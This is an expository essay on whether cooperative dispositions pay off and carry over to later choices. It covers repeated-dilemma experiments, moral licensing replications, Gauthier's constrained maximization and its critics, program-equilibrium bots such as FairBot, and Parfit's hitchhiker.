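The online result also makes up for a weakness of the Harvard experiments, in which Peysakhovich and Rand assigned whole sessions to a treatment. The first experiment had only six sessions, and people in the same session influence one another, so its 96 participants provide less evidence than 96 independent participants would. Online, each participant faced strategies that other people had already chosen for the whole series of games, so one participant's choices did not affect another's.

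However, all four partners in the cooperative treatment began by cooperating and then copied the participant's previous move, while all four in the other treatment always defected. Participants in the cooperative treatment may therefore have given more because their partners had treated them well, rather than because they had cooperated themselves. The carry-over claim requires the effect to come from a person's own cooperation, which none of the three experiments separates from the partners' cooperation.

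### The social heuristics hypothesis

Peysakhovich and Rand explain their results with the social heuristics hypothesis, which says that people turn behaviour that usually benefits them in daily life into an automatic default, so they don't have to think through each case. In an unusual case, such as an anonymous encounter that will never recur, they follow the default unless they stop to think. If they do stop, they realize that selfishness would benefit them more.

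If this is right, practice should have less effect on people who tend to override their first response. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this with three short puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. In one, Mark and Adam have a combined age of 28, and Mark is 20 years older than Adam. Many people's first thought is that Adam is 8, but he is 4. The 65 participants who got at least one puzzle wrong transferred 16 percentage points more after long games than after short ones. The 31 who got them all right transferred 3 points less after long games than after short ones, but this difference was not significant.

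Other evidence comes from experiments that push people to decide quickly or to deliberate. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies, Rand found that deliberation reduced cooperation in one-off games, although several individual studies found no effect.

The hypothesis is a problem for the self-modification argument because the argument addresses people who work out what benefits them most, and they are especially likely to override a cooperative default. A causal decision theorist who picks up a habit of cooperating must therefore also avoid reconsidering it in each encounter. The evidence for this problem is limited, though, because only 31 people solved all the puzzles, and they may have differed from the others in ways other than their readiness to reflect.

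### Fines from a central authority

In the repeated dilemmas, players had a reason to cooperate because their partners could retaliate. Laws and institutions also provide incentives, but these sometimes backfire. When Israeli day-care centres introduced fines for collecting children late, parents came late more often, perhaps because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand examined whether fines can make people more generous afterwards. They had 516 Americans play ten rounds of a public goods game online in groups of three. In each round, every player received 140 points and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.2 or 1.5 and divided the total equally. Some groups had no inspections. In the others, each player had a 5 to 20 percent chance of being inspected in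 every round, and inspected players lost 1.5 points for every point they had withheld.

Players contributed 46 percent of their points without inspections and 83 percent with them. Even a 5 percent chance of inspection produced the increase. Withholding points was still more profitable, since a player who withheld a point gained 0.5 or 0.6 of a point, after allowing for her smaller share of the pot, and the expected fine was at most 0.3. So if the players acquired a habit of contributing, it can't have been because contributing was the most profitable strategy. They may have overestimated the risk, or taken the inspections as a sign of what others expected of them.

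Afterwards, participants played a dictator game with a stranger from outside the group. Those who had faced inspections gave 32.4 percent of their points, compared with 25.3 percent for the others. Among participants who played the dictator game straight after the public goods game, the figures were 36.8 and 25.2 percent. Among those who played another game in between, they were 28.1 and 25.5 percent, and the difference was not significant. The effect may fade quickly, but the difference between the two orders could also be due to chance.

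In the game that sometimes came in between, which measured punishment, participants could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had taken money from a third person. Inspections had no significant direct effect on how much they spent. Participants from the inspected groups punished more only if they had just played the dictator game, and a statistical analysis suggested that their greater generosity in that game accounted for the difference.

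Stagnaro and colleagues think this supports the social heuristics hypothesis. The fines gave participants a reason to contribute but no reason to punish others, so they should have formed a habit only of giving. If they had come to see cooperation as a norm, they should also have become more willing to punish people who violated it.

The second Harvard experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Its 122 participants could also punish selfishness towards others, and those who had played long games spent about a quarter more on punishing the most selfish acts. Peysakhovich and Rand inferred that these participants had acquired a norm. The results may differ because players in a repeated dilemma punish each other by withdrawing cooperation, so they practise punishing as well as cooperating. In the public goods game, the authority did all the punishing. If this is right, people carry over the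 particular behaviour they have practised, and an agent who practises helping may become more helpful without becoming more cooperative in general.

### Moving between long and short games

In early 2016, 168 participants at the Kellogg School of Management played both long and short games, with 25 rounds of each. Some started with the long games and others with the short ones. The participants also played a dictator game before and after these dilemmas.

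Participants who moved from long to short games cooperated 48 percent of the time in the last long round and 40 percent in the first short one. Cooperation then fell quickly as they adjusted. The initial 40 percent may not reflect a habit carried over from the long games, because participants who started with the short games cooperated about as much in their first round. Those participants may have brought a habit of cooperating from daily life, or they may just have needed time to understand the game. Participants who moved from short to long games immediately raised their cooperation from 18 to 55 percent, so practice in defecting did not stop them from cooperating when it benefited them.

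The order of the games made no difference to generosity. In the final dictator game, participants gave 19.6 units out of 100 if they had started with the long games and 19.0 if they had started with the short ones. This suggests that the most recent environment has no special influence. The result doesn't contradict the Harvard findings, because everyone had experienced both environments by then. Participants also cooperated only about half the time in the long games, which may be too little to form a habit.

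In both groups, gifts fell by 5.7 units between the first dictator game and the last. The short games may have made people less generous, and the long games may not have made up for it. The Harvard experiments can't rule this out for their participants, because no comparison group skipped the first stage. For the self-modification argument, it doesn't matter whether cooperating makes people more cooperative or defecting makes them less so, because an agent deciding whether to cooperate today has to compare the effects of both acts.

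How long the effect lasts matters more, because a disposition that fades after a few encounters has little time to produce benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. Earlier experiments also found that cooperation persisted only briefly after the incentives for it ended. Peysakhovich and Rand reply that real environments are usually stable, so people's daily dealings keep renewing their habits. They add that even a brief effect can have lasting results if it leads a group to settle on mutual cooperation. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, found that contributions to a public good did not return to their original level immediately after incentives ended, and that rewards had more persistent effects than sanctions. However, their participants kept playing the same kind of game, which is an easier test than moving to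 a new one.

Some experiments have found no carry-over. In 2004, Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck found that people behaved the same way in a one-off trust game whether they had previously played repeatedly with one partner or with a series of strangers.

### When a good deed leads to a worse one

A good deed might also make a person more likely to do something bad afterwards, an effect psychologists call "moral licensing". In a 2001 study, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some participants a chance to reject prejudiced statements. These participants later expressed more discriminatory views than the others about whom to hire for an imaginary job.

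One explanation for moral licensing is that people feel their good deeds earn them moral credit, which entitles them to behave worse later. Another is that people treat a good deed as evidence of their good character, so a questionable act afterwards looks innocent to them. Like the theory of self-signalling, the second explanation assumes that people infer their character from their own acts, but it predicts the opposite behaviour. If licensing is strong, cooperating today could make an agent less likely to cooperate tomorrow.

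Early reviews suggested that the moral licensing effect was moderate and reliable. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. They also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, as one would expect if journals prefer positive results. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this bias in two ways and got estimates of −0.05 and 0.18. A negative estimate means that good deeds led to slightly better behaviour.

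Replications have weakened the case further. A large multi-laboratory project repeated Monin and Miller's study and found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. Qinyu Xiao and colleagues later repeated it as a registered report, *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), whose plan reviewers approved before any data existed. The editor, Chambers (2024), summarized the result in his title, *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*.

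Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, tested the wider literature by repeating a random selection of studies online, with samples two and a half times the original size. Licensing had appeared in 73 percent of the original findings, but it appeared in only two of the 25 findings in the replications, one of them marginal. Five others showed consistency, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, and the remaining 18 showed no significant effect. The replications remove much of the worry that cooperation undermines itself, but they give little support to the claim that it carries over, because a good deed usually had no detectable effect in either direction.

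Licensing may also depend on the kind of behaviour that follows. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 217 estimates from 31,242 participants. They found reliable licensing, of 0.25 standard deviations, in studies that measured bad acts such as cheating, but not in studies that measured good acts such as donating. A prisoner's dilemma is hard to classify this way because defecting can be seen as withholding help or as cheating a partner. The licensing estimate also draws on a literature whose findings Donnelly and colleagues mostly failed to reproduce.

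Moral licensing may also depend more on reputation than on character. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a preregistered 2025 meta-analysis of 115 experiments, reports stronger licensing when people are observed. If people use a good reputation as cover for later misconduct, a visible record of cooperation is a poorer guide to what they will do next.

### Choosing to become more cooperative

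The best evidence that one good act leads a person to do more comes from "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which a small request is followed by a larger one. In a 1979 study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up as donors than people who had not received the first request. Ferguson and colleagues put the average effect of small charitable requests at 0.44 standard deviations. Agreeing to such a request is a free choice, so these experiments come closer to the self-modification argument than the repeated dilemmas do. But the participants agreed because someone asked them to, not because they wanted to change themselves.

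In all these experiments, the experimenters chose the environment for the repeated dilemmas, and the participants responded to its incentives. The results support a limited form of the carry-over claim, that a period of cooperation among cooperative partners can make people more generous to strangers soon afterwards. They don't show whether someone can produce this effect deliberately, by adopting a policy of cooperating in order to become a cooperator.

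The Harvard experiment also involved far more practice than the example for the cost-benefit model, in which a single costly act had to raise the chance of a cooperative disposition by at least 0.125 to be worthwhile. At Harvard, about fifty rounds, in which cooperating was mostly profitable anyway, raised average transfers by 10 percentage points. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that one act of cooperation at a loss would rarely change a person's disposition enough to be worthwhile.

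Mullen and Monin proposed in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2015) that people tend towards consistency when they think abstractly about how an act relates to their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. A person who adopts a policy of cooperating would naturally think abstractly, which might increase the effect of each cooperative act on later behavior. But Ferguson and colleagues compared the predictions of several theories with the combined evidence and concluded that no current theory readily explains the pattern.

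An agent who wants to become more cooperative could also choose her surroundings, for example by joining a firm that rewards people for helping one another. There she would get the long practice that a single act can't provide, and she would sacrifice little because her help would be rewarded. The experiments give her some reason to expect this practice to affect how she treats strangers outside the firm. If she is as reflective as the participants who solved all the puzzles, though, she has less reason to expect the habit to hold when she stops to calculate.

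## Gauthier's constrained maximizer: when a readable disposition pays

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued that even a selfish person who calculates carefully will want to be a cooperator, provided that others can see what sort of person she is. He made this argument in chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a book that tries to derive morality from self-interest. The preceding chapter covers the terms rational bargainers would agree on, and chapter VI takes up Thomas Hobbes's problem of why anyone should keep an agreement when they would gain more by breaking it.

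### Two ways of choosing

A straightforward maximizer does whatever benefits him most in each choice, so he defects in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit her more. Gauthier's full definition also requires the terms of cooperation to be nearly fair. Mintoff (1993) points out in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that the definition becomes much simpler in the standard dilemma, which has only one cooperative arrangement. The constrained maximizer estimates the chance that her partner will cooperate, and she cooperates if cooperating would give her more, on average, than mutual defection.

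With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected payoff of cooperating is twice the partner's chance of cooperating. The constrained maximizer compares this with the 1 she would get from mutual defection, so she cooperates when she thinks her partner is more likely than not to cooperate. The straightforward maximizer instead compares cooperating with defecting, which always gives him 1 more.

A constrained maximizer may cooperate even when doing so brings no future benefit, unlike a far-sighted opportunist. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, illustrates the difference with a repeated dilemma that has a known last round. Both kinds of player may cooperate first and then copy their partner's previous move. In the last round, the straightforward maximizer defects, but the constrained maximizer still cooperates if she expects her partner to be a constrained maximizer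 too.

The constrained maximizer gets less in that round than she could. McClennen explains that her disposition benefits her through the opportunities it brings, not through the choices she makes. Hume's farmer with the later crop, for instance, won't help a neighbour he knows to be a straightforward maximizer, so the neighbour never gets the chance to let him down.

### When everyone is transparent

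Gauthier begins with transparent agents, whose dispositions others can read with certainty. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximizers. A constrained maximizer gets 2 when she meets another and 1 when she meets a straightforward maximizer, because she recognizes him and defects. Her average is 1 + r. A straightforward maximizer always gets 1, since nobody cooperates with him. So constrained maximization does better if there are any other constrained maximizers, and equally well if there are none.

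Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* describes Gauthier's chapter as a competition between this argument and a rival one, which Gauthier rejects. According to the rival argument, if the others cooperate, a straightforward maximizer gets 3 and a constrained maximizer gets 2, and if the others defect, both get 1, so it is better to be a straightforward maximizer. The mistake is to assume that the others will behave the same way whichever disposition one has, because transparent agents respond to each other's dispositions.

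A causal decision theorist can accept this correction, because the agent's disposition influences the partner's choice if the partner reads it before choosing, whereas the act itself does not.

### When others can only make a good guess

Real people are at best translucent, which means that others can read them with better than chance accuracy, but not perfectly. Gauthier worked out how well they must read one another for the disposition to pay. He set the payoff for defecting against a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector at 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u″ and mutual defection is worth u′, which is less. Three probabilities matter:

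- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate. Otherwise, both defect.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer misreads a straightforward maximizer and cooperates with him, while he recognizes her and defects.
- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and so the chance of meeting one.

If nobody ever cooperated, everyone would get u′. A constrained maximizer improves on this by u″ − u′ when she and another constrained maximizer recognize each other, and she loses u′ when a straightforward maximizer takes advantage of her. Her expected payoff is

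u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximizer gets u′ unless he meets a constrained maximizer who misreads him, in which case he gets 1. His expected payoff is

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Constrained maximization is better if the first expression exceeds the second. Subtracting u′ from both, collecting the terms with q on one side and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

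The first term on the right reflects what a constrained maximizer gives up by not deceiving other constrained maximizers. The second reflects what she loses to straightforward maximizers, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

Dividing the standard payoffs by three puts them on Gauthier's scale, with u″ at 2/3 and u′ at 1/3. The right-hand side is then 2 + (1 − r)/r, which simplifies to 1 + 1/r. The table gives this threshold for several populations, along with the average payoffs, on the original scale from 0 to 3, when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2.

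| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed | Constrained maximizer gets | Straightforward maximizer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 9/10 | 2.1 | 1.70 | 1.36 |

Even in a population almost entirely of constrained maximizers, the disposition benefits its holder only if p is more than twice q. If people recognize each other only slightly better than chance, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.4, it is never beneficial with these payoffs. At 0.8 and 0.2, it is beneficial only when more than a third of the population already has it. Someone who becomes a constrained maximizer therefore gains a good deal in a mostly cooperative group but nothing as one of the first among opportunists.

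The figures in the first row assume that a constrained maximizer trusts her reading of each partner. If she knows how rare her kind is, she should be more sceptical. When only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, only 31 percent of the people who look like constrained maximizers really are. Cooperating with such a person is worth about 0.6 to her, which is less than 1, so by Gauthier's definition she should defect. If all constrained maximizers reason this way, everyone gets 1, and the disposition neither helps nor harms them.

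They could also demand more evidence before they cooperate. Suppose this reduces p from 0.8 to 0.5 and q from 0.2 to 0.05. They miss many good partners, but p/q rises from 4 to 10, and the share at which the disposition breaks even falls from a third to a ninth. It can therefore be worth losing some opportunities to cooperate to keep opportunists out.

The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions help people read each other. Guilt makes cheating unpleasant before its longer-term consequences arrive. It also tends to show in a blush or a change of voice, which most people find hard to control. If opportunists could easily imitate these signs, q would rise towards p and the signs would become useless. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan later let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a one-off dilemma, and found that they predicted each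 other's choices better than chance. This supports the assumption that people are translucent, but Gauthier's condition requires considerably more than beating chance.

### Whether the comparison is sound

Gauthier assumes that two constrained maximizers either recognize each other or both defect. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) adds the possibility that only one recognizes the other, so that one exploits the other by accident. If p is each person's separate chance of recognizing the other, then with the standard payoffs both still do as well on average as if recognition were always mutual. The victim loses 1 and the accidental exploiter gains 2, and each person is equally likely to be in either position.

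Accidents matter more when a betrayal is very harmful. Suppose that cooperating with a defector is worth −5 instead of 0. A constrained maximizer has recognized another and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he has recognized her. The expected value of cooperating is then 2 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2, or 0.6. This is less than she would get from mutual defection, so by definition she defects, even though both are constrained maximizers.

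Another objection concerns the share r, which Gauthier treats as fixed while an agent chooses a disposition. Sobel asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on the agent's. Mintoff finds Gauthier inconsistent, because he holds that people deciding whether to cooperate must take one another's reasoning into account, yet lets them choose their dispositions as if nobody else were choosing. Franssen concludes that the argument applies only to a single agent who enters a population of simple rule-followers.

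Gauthier describes the choice of a disposition as just a device for showing which disposition pays. Mintoff doubts that this helps, because whether a disposition pays also depends on which dispositions other people have, and they are reasoning about the same question. A case in which two people choose their dispositions at the same time, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, shows how serious the problem is. Each cell lists your own average payoff first.

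| | The other becomes constrained | The other stays straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| You become constrained | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| You stay straightforward | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

You should become a constrained maximizer if the other person does, but not otherwise. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual constraint is stable once both people expect it. But mutual straightforward maximization is stable in the same way, and Gauthier's comparison doesn't show which of the two rational people should expect. The objection has less force against the argument for transparent agents. If agents are transparent, a constrained maximizer gets 2 if the other person is one too and 1 if he isn't, while a straightforward maximizer gets 1 either way, so becoming a constrained maximizer can't leave her worse off.

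Gauthier argues that cooperation will collapse unless constrained maximizers exclude straightforward maximizers from its benefits. His definition of a constrained maximizer guarantees this exclusion in a two-person dilemma, because cooperating with a known defector is worth less than mutual defection. Sobel uses a three-person dilemma to show that the definition doesn't guarantee it in general. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, and Level is a straightforward maximizer who will confess. If Row and Column both stay silent, each gets 3, compared with 2 if all three confess. They therefore stay silent, although they know that Level is taking advantage of them.

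Row and Column both benefit from their disposition. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, he would confess. Column would get only 1 by staying silent alone, so he would confess too, and Row would end up with 2 instead of 3. Level has no such reason to change, because the others stay silent even though he is a straightforward maximizer. Sobel (1996), in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?*, points out more generally that nothing in Gauthier's definition requires constrained maximizers to exclude straightforward ones.

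A defender of Gauthier could amend the definition so that Row and Column cooperate only if all three do. If Level can see this and can change, he now has a reason to. But if he stays as he is, Row and Column each lose 1 by refusing to cooperate. Which disposition gives them the highest payoff therefore depends on whether Level will respond to it.

### Who commits first?

Even two transparent constrained maximizers might fail to cooperate. Each cooperates if and only if she expects the other to, so both cooperating is consistent with their rules, but both defecting is too. Neither can therefore predict the other's choice just from knowing her rule.

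Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with everyone she recognizes as a constrained maximizer is circular, because to check whether a partner fits the definition, she would already have to know whom it covers. Richmond Campbell proposed a test that avoids this problem. She would check whether her partner would cooperate if he moved second and had seen her cooperate. Mintoff objects that a trustworthy but suspicious man could pass this test. He would always return a favour, but he defects when both players must choose at once because he fears that his partner will exploit him. A constrained maximizer who relied on the test would cooperate with him while knowing that he would defect.

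Mintoff, developing an idea of Sobel's, moves the self-reference into a promise. Each person promises to lay down her arms if and only if the other makes this very promise. Each can hear whether the other has made the promise without first working out what the other will do, so neither has to wait. If both make the promise and keep it, both disarm. But each still needs to know that the other keeps promises, so the promise solves the circularity problem without making dispositions readable.

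In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson wrote the players as computer programs that could examine one another before moving. An obvious way to write a constrained maximizer is to have it run its opponent's program to find out what the opponent will do. But if the opponent does the same, each run starts another run, and neither program ever moves.

A program can avoid this by comparing texts and cooperating only with exact copies of itself. Like Mintoff's promise, this rule refers to itself harmlessly. However, the program will defect against an equally cooperative opponent whose text differs by one irrelevant line.

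Danielson also argued that a constrained maximizer could do better by being more selfish, because she cooperates even with people who would cooperate whatever she did. He described a "reciprocal cooperator" that cooperates only when it must to gain the other player's cooperation, and so exploits unconditional cooperators. If such players do better, a self-interested agent has reason to adopt a harsher disposition than the one Gauthier hoped to justify.

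In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a program called FairBot that can cooperate with opponents whose code differs from its own. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

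It is less obvious what happens when FairBot plays against itself. Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument that S is true has four steps:

1. If S has a proof, FairBot's search will find it, and FairBot will cooperate. So if S is provable, S is true.
2. The proof system can establish this conditional, because it follows from how FairBot works.
3. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system of this kind that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
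4. S therefore has a proof. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

The rule "I cooperate if you will" left two outcomes open, while "I cooperate if I can prove that you will" leads to cooperation. The original FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do, but Andrew Critch later showed that a version with a limited search also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot, also described in the 2014 paper, exploits them, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does, but still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

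Caspar Oesterheld suggested a simpler solution in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, the chain of runs ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright, and every earlier run then copies that move. If the probability is 5 percent, the chain has about 20 runs on average. Against an opponent that always defects, the program loses out only 5 percent of the time.

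All these programs need access to their opponent's code, which amounts to setting p at 1 and q at 0. They show that a conditional disposition can be coherent, but not that people can read one another well enough to use it. People may also be able to abandon a disposition after revealing it to a partner and before acting, whereas a program runs as written.

### A disposition that one could abandon

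In *Two Gauthiers?* (1989), Duncan MacIntosh uses this possibility to pose a dilemma for Gauthier. He first considers the disposition as a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes a person cooperate whatever she prefers at the time.

Suppose she can switch the mechanism off. She shows it to her partner, and he cooperates. She will now get 2 if she keeps it on and 3 if she switches it off and defects. Gauthier holds that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it pays to have. At this point, it pays to have the straightforward maximizer's disposition, so even by Gauthier's standard she should switch it off and defect. A partner who foresees this won't cooperate, which makes the mechanism useless.

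Now suppose she can't switch the mechanism off. Her partner can rely on her, and both get 2. But when she cooperates, the mechanism makes her act against her preferences. MacIntosh concludes that she doesn't cooperate voluntarily or rationally, although she was rational to acquire the mechanism. Gauthier wants her cooperation to be both voluntary and rational. He relies on the transfer principle, the claim that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

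An agent who only wants to know whether to become a constrained maximizer can accept an irrevocable mechanism without worrying about this. She gets 2 instead of 1 with each constrained maximizer who recognizes her, regardless of how philosophers classify her later acts. MacIntosh's dilemma threatens the action claim, but it threatens the payoff claim only if she can't make the disposition last.

Mintoff replied that a person can constrain herself both rationally and voluntarily. He relies on an account of intention that many philosophers now share, on which forming an intention settles the question of what to do. Someone who has made a commitment considers only the options that fit it, rather than weighing all her options again at every moment. She could reopen the question, so nothing forces her to cooperate. But when she made the commitment, she already expected her partner to cooperate,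 so her partner's cooperation gives her no new reason to reconsider.

This needs some limit, or people would have to carry out disastrous commitments. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Mintoff quotes the condition Gauthier adopted in 1994: keeping a commitment must leave the agent better off than she would have been without one. Mutual cooperation meets this condition because it brings her 2 rather than 1, even though defecting would bring 3.

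The reply shows that a stable disposition needn't be a compulsion. People who keep their promises could usually break them, and we don't think of them as hypnotized. The reply is less convincing against a causal decision theorist, who will say that an extra payoff of 1 is a good reason to reconsider. If Mintoff answers that a policy of not reconsidering does better overall, he is again defending an act by the benefits of the disposition behind it.

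### Changing one's preferences instead

MacIntosh thinks that the constrained maximizer should change what she wants. If she comes to prefer cooperating with people who share this preference, she no longer needs a mechanism to hold her to it. Her original preferences justify the change, because with partners of the same kind it gives her a payoff of 2 instead of 1. After the change, she would rather cooperate with such a partner than exploit him, so her new preferences justify cooperating and give her no reason to change back.

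The new preferences must meet strict requirements. *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (MacIntosh, 1991) shows this by examining two sets of preferences that the economist Amartya Sen had proposed for moral people.

| Preferences | Outcomes from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defecting alone, both cooperating, both defecting, cooperating alone |
| Sen's "assurance game" | both cooperating, defecting alone, both defecting, cooperating alone |
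| Sen's "other-regarding" preferences | both cooperating, cooperating alone, defecting alone, both defecting |

A person with other-regarding preferences cooperates with everyone, so a selfish agent who adopted them would be easy to exploit. Assurance preferences are safer, because a person who has them wants to cooperate only if her partner does. Two people with these preferences will both cooperate if one can see the other's move before choosing. But if they choose in secret, each one's choice again depends on what the other will do. A person with assurance preferences also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, although by her original preferences she would have done better to exploit them.

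MacIntosh's solution is to give an agent preferences that depend on her partner's preferences, not on his move. Her strongest preference is to defect against three groups: people she knows have defected or are likely to, unconditional defectors, and unconditional cooperators. Her second preference is for mutual cooperation, and she would rather cooperate with people who share these preferences than exploit them. When she meets someone who shares them, she has a reason to cooperate without waiting for his move. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, she exploits people who would cooperate with anyone.

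Frank's account of guilt suggests how such a preference could work. If cheating a fellow cooperator causes guilt that outweighs the extra payoff of 1, cooperating becomes the better choice even for someone who cares only about how she feels. Gauthier expected societies to encourage such feelings, but he didn't want his argument to depend on them. If it did, a straightforward maximizer who lacked them could say the argument didn't apply to him.

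Sobel holds that a preference is rational if it would survive full reflection on its object, whatever the consequences of having it. If someone knew that only people who don't want wealth ever get it, she would benefit from losing her desire for wealth. But the desire could still be rational, because she may want wealth for what it makes possible. Likewise, the benefits of preferring cooperation may give a person reason to cultivate that preference without making the preference itself rational.

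A more practical doubt is whether anyone can change her preferences on purpose, and MacIntosh acknowledges that they may not be under direct rational control. He also sees a puzzle about who benefits, because the agent gives up her old preferences to get what they favoured, and getting it then satisfies no preference she still has. The puzzle does not arise if she still values the original payoffs but cares more about not cheating agents like herself. Mutual cooperation then gives her the payoff of 2, which she still values, and she does not want to cheat to get 3.

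## Parfit's hitchhiker: from a rational disposition to a rational act

A constrained maximizer's prospects depend partly on how many other people share her disposition. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a simpler case, in which only one person's disposition matters. A man's car breaks down in a desert, and the only other driver there is a stranger. He has no money with him, so he promises her a large reward if she drives him home. But he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying her would be worse for him. He knows that he wouldn't pay, and he can't lie convincingly, so she can tell. She drives off, and he spends the night in the desert. If he had been the sort of person who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him, she would have taken him home.

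Deciding to pay would get the man home, but Parfit argues that he can't make that decision, because people can't decide to do what they know they won't do. As long as the man knows that he never acts against his own interests, he knows that he will keep the money. He could decide to pay only if he had already become a different sort of person.

The stakes are higher in later versions. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, the traveller is dying of thirst, the driver is an expert on facial expressions, and the ride costs $1,000, to be withdrawn from a cash machine in town.

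### What it is worth to be a payer

Let v be the value of being rescued, f the payment, and p the probability that the driver reads the traveller correctly. She rescues him if she thinks he will pay. A payer gets his lift with probability p and then hands over f, so his expected payoff is p(v − f). A non-payer gets a lift only if she misreads him, and he keeps his money, so he can expect (1 − p)v. Being a payer is better if

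(2p − 1)v > pf

This is the condition ab > k from the model of carry-over, applied to a single encounter. The disposition raises the driver's chance of helping from 1 − p to p, so a is 2p − 1. The benefit b is v, and the expected cost k is pf because he pays only if she rescues him.

If the traveller values his life at $1,000,000 and the price is $1,000, the driver's accuracy, p, must be above about 0.50025 for him to benefit from being a payer. With a driver who is right nine times in ten, a payer can expect $899,100 and a non-payer $100,000. The required accuracy rises as the price gets closer to the value of the lift. Suppose that, as in the original story, the traveller risks only an unpleasant night, which he would give $1,500 to avoid. If the reward is $1,000, the driver must be right more than three quarters of the time. If the reward is worth as much to him as the lift, he never benefits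 from being a payer, however accurate the driver is.

Parfit notes that it might be better still to seem trustworthy and remain selfish. With $1,000,000 at stake, however, a deceiver would have to be very convincing. If the driver recognizes genuine payers 90 percent of the time, a deceiver does better than a genuine payer only if he fools the driver more than 89.9 percent of the time.

The payoff claim is therefore much easier to defend for the traveller than for constrained maximizers, whose gains from cooperation were small compared with what they gave up. The traveller also doesn't need anyone else to share his disposition.

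Causal and evidential decision theory agree in this case, unlike in the dilemma with a twin. Once the traveller is in town, paying can't cause his rescue, which has already happened, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT does too, as Arbital's article points out, because he can already see that he is in town, and paying would give him no further evidence of his rescue. If he follows either theory and can't change himself beforehand, he dies in the desert.

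### The transfer principle and the drug

Now suppose he did change himself, perhaps years ago by practising with small promises, and the driver has brought him safely home. He will never see her again, and nobody else will find out what he does. Is it rational for him to pay?

Gauthier answers that paying is rational because it was rational to become a person who pays. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this transfer principle the Inheritance Principle. He takes Gauthier to mean that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, her choices are rational too.

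Parfit rejects the principle. He considers the self-interest theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible, and that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. The theory recommends that the selfish traveller make himself trustworthy if he can, since that would benefit him. If he could change and doesn't, his fate doesn't count against the theory, just as a patient's death doesn't count against a doctor whose advice to move to a healthier climate he refused. But the theory judges the act of paying by the effects of that act alone, so it implies that the trustworthy man acts irrationally when he pays.

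One can coherently recommend that someone become disposed to act irrationally, as Parfit's story of the robber and the man with the safe shows. The drug that protects the man from threats may also make him harm himself or his children, but he has no gun, so this danger is small compared with the danger that the robber will kill them all. On any plausible theory, it is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally. He can't avoid acting irrationally by refusing the drug, because refusing would also be irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

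Parfit has another example in which the irrational acts are voluntary, unlike those of a man in a drugged frenzy, who hardly chooses what he does. Kate is a writer who thinks only happiness is good for her. Her strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible, and she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. If she cared less about the books, she would find her work boring and be less happy overall. She could stop earlier on any given evening, and by her own theory she should, but in practice she would stop only if she cared less. She can therefore say that her overwork is irrational but she isn't, since it would be irrational to get rid of the desire that causes it.

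The traveller can think about his payment in the same way. He can be someone who pays without convincing himself that paying is rational. If ordinary people can be like Kate, a causal decision theorist can accept the first two claims of the self-modification argument, become a payer, and still believe that each payment is a mistake.

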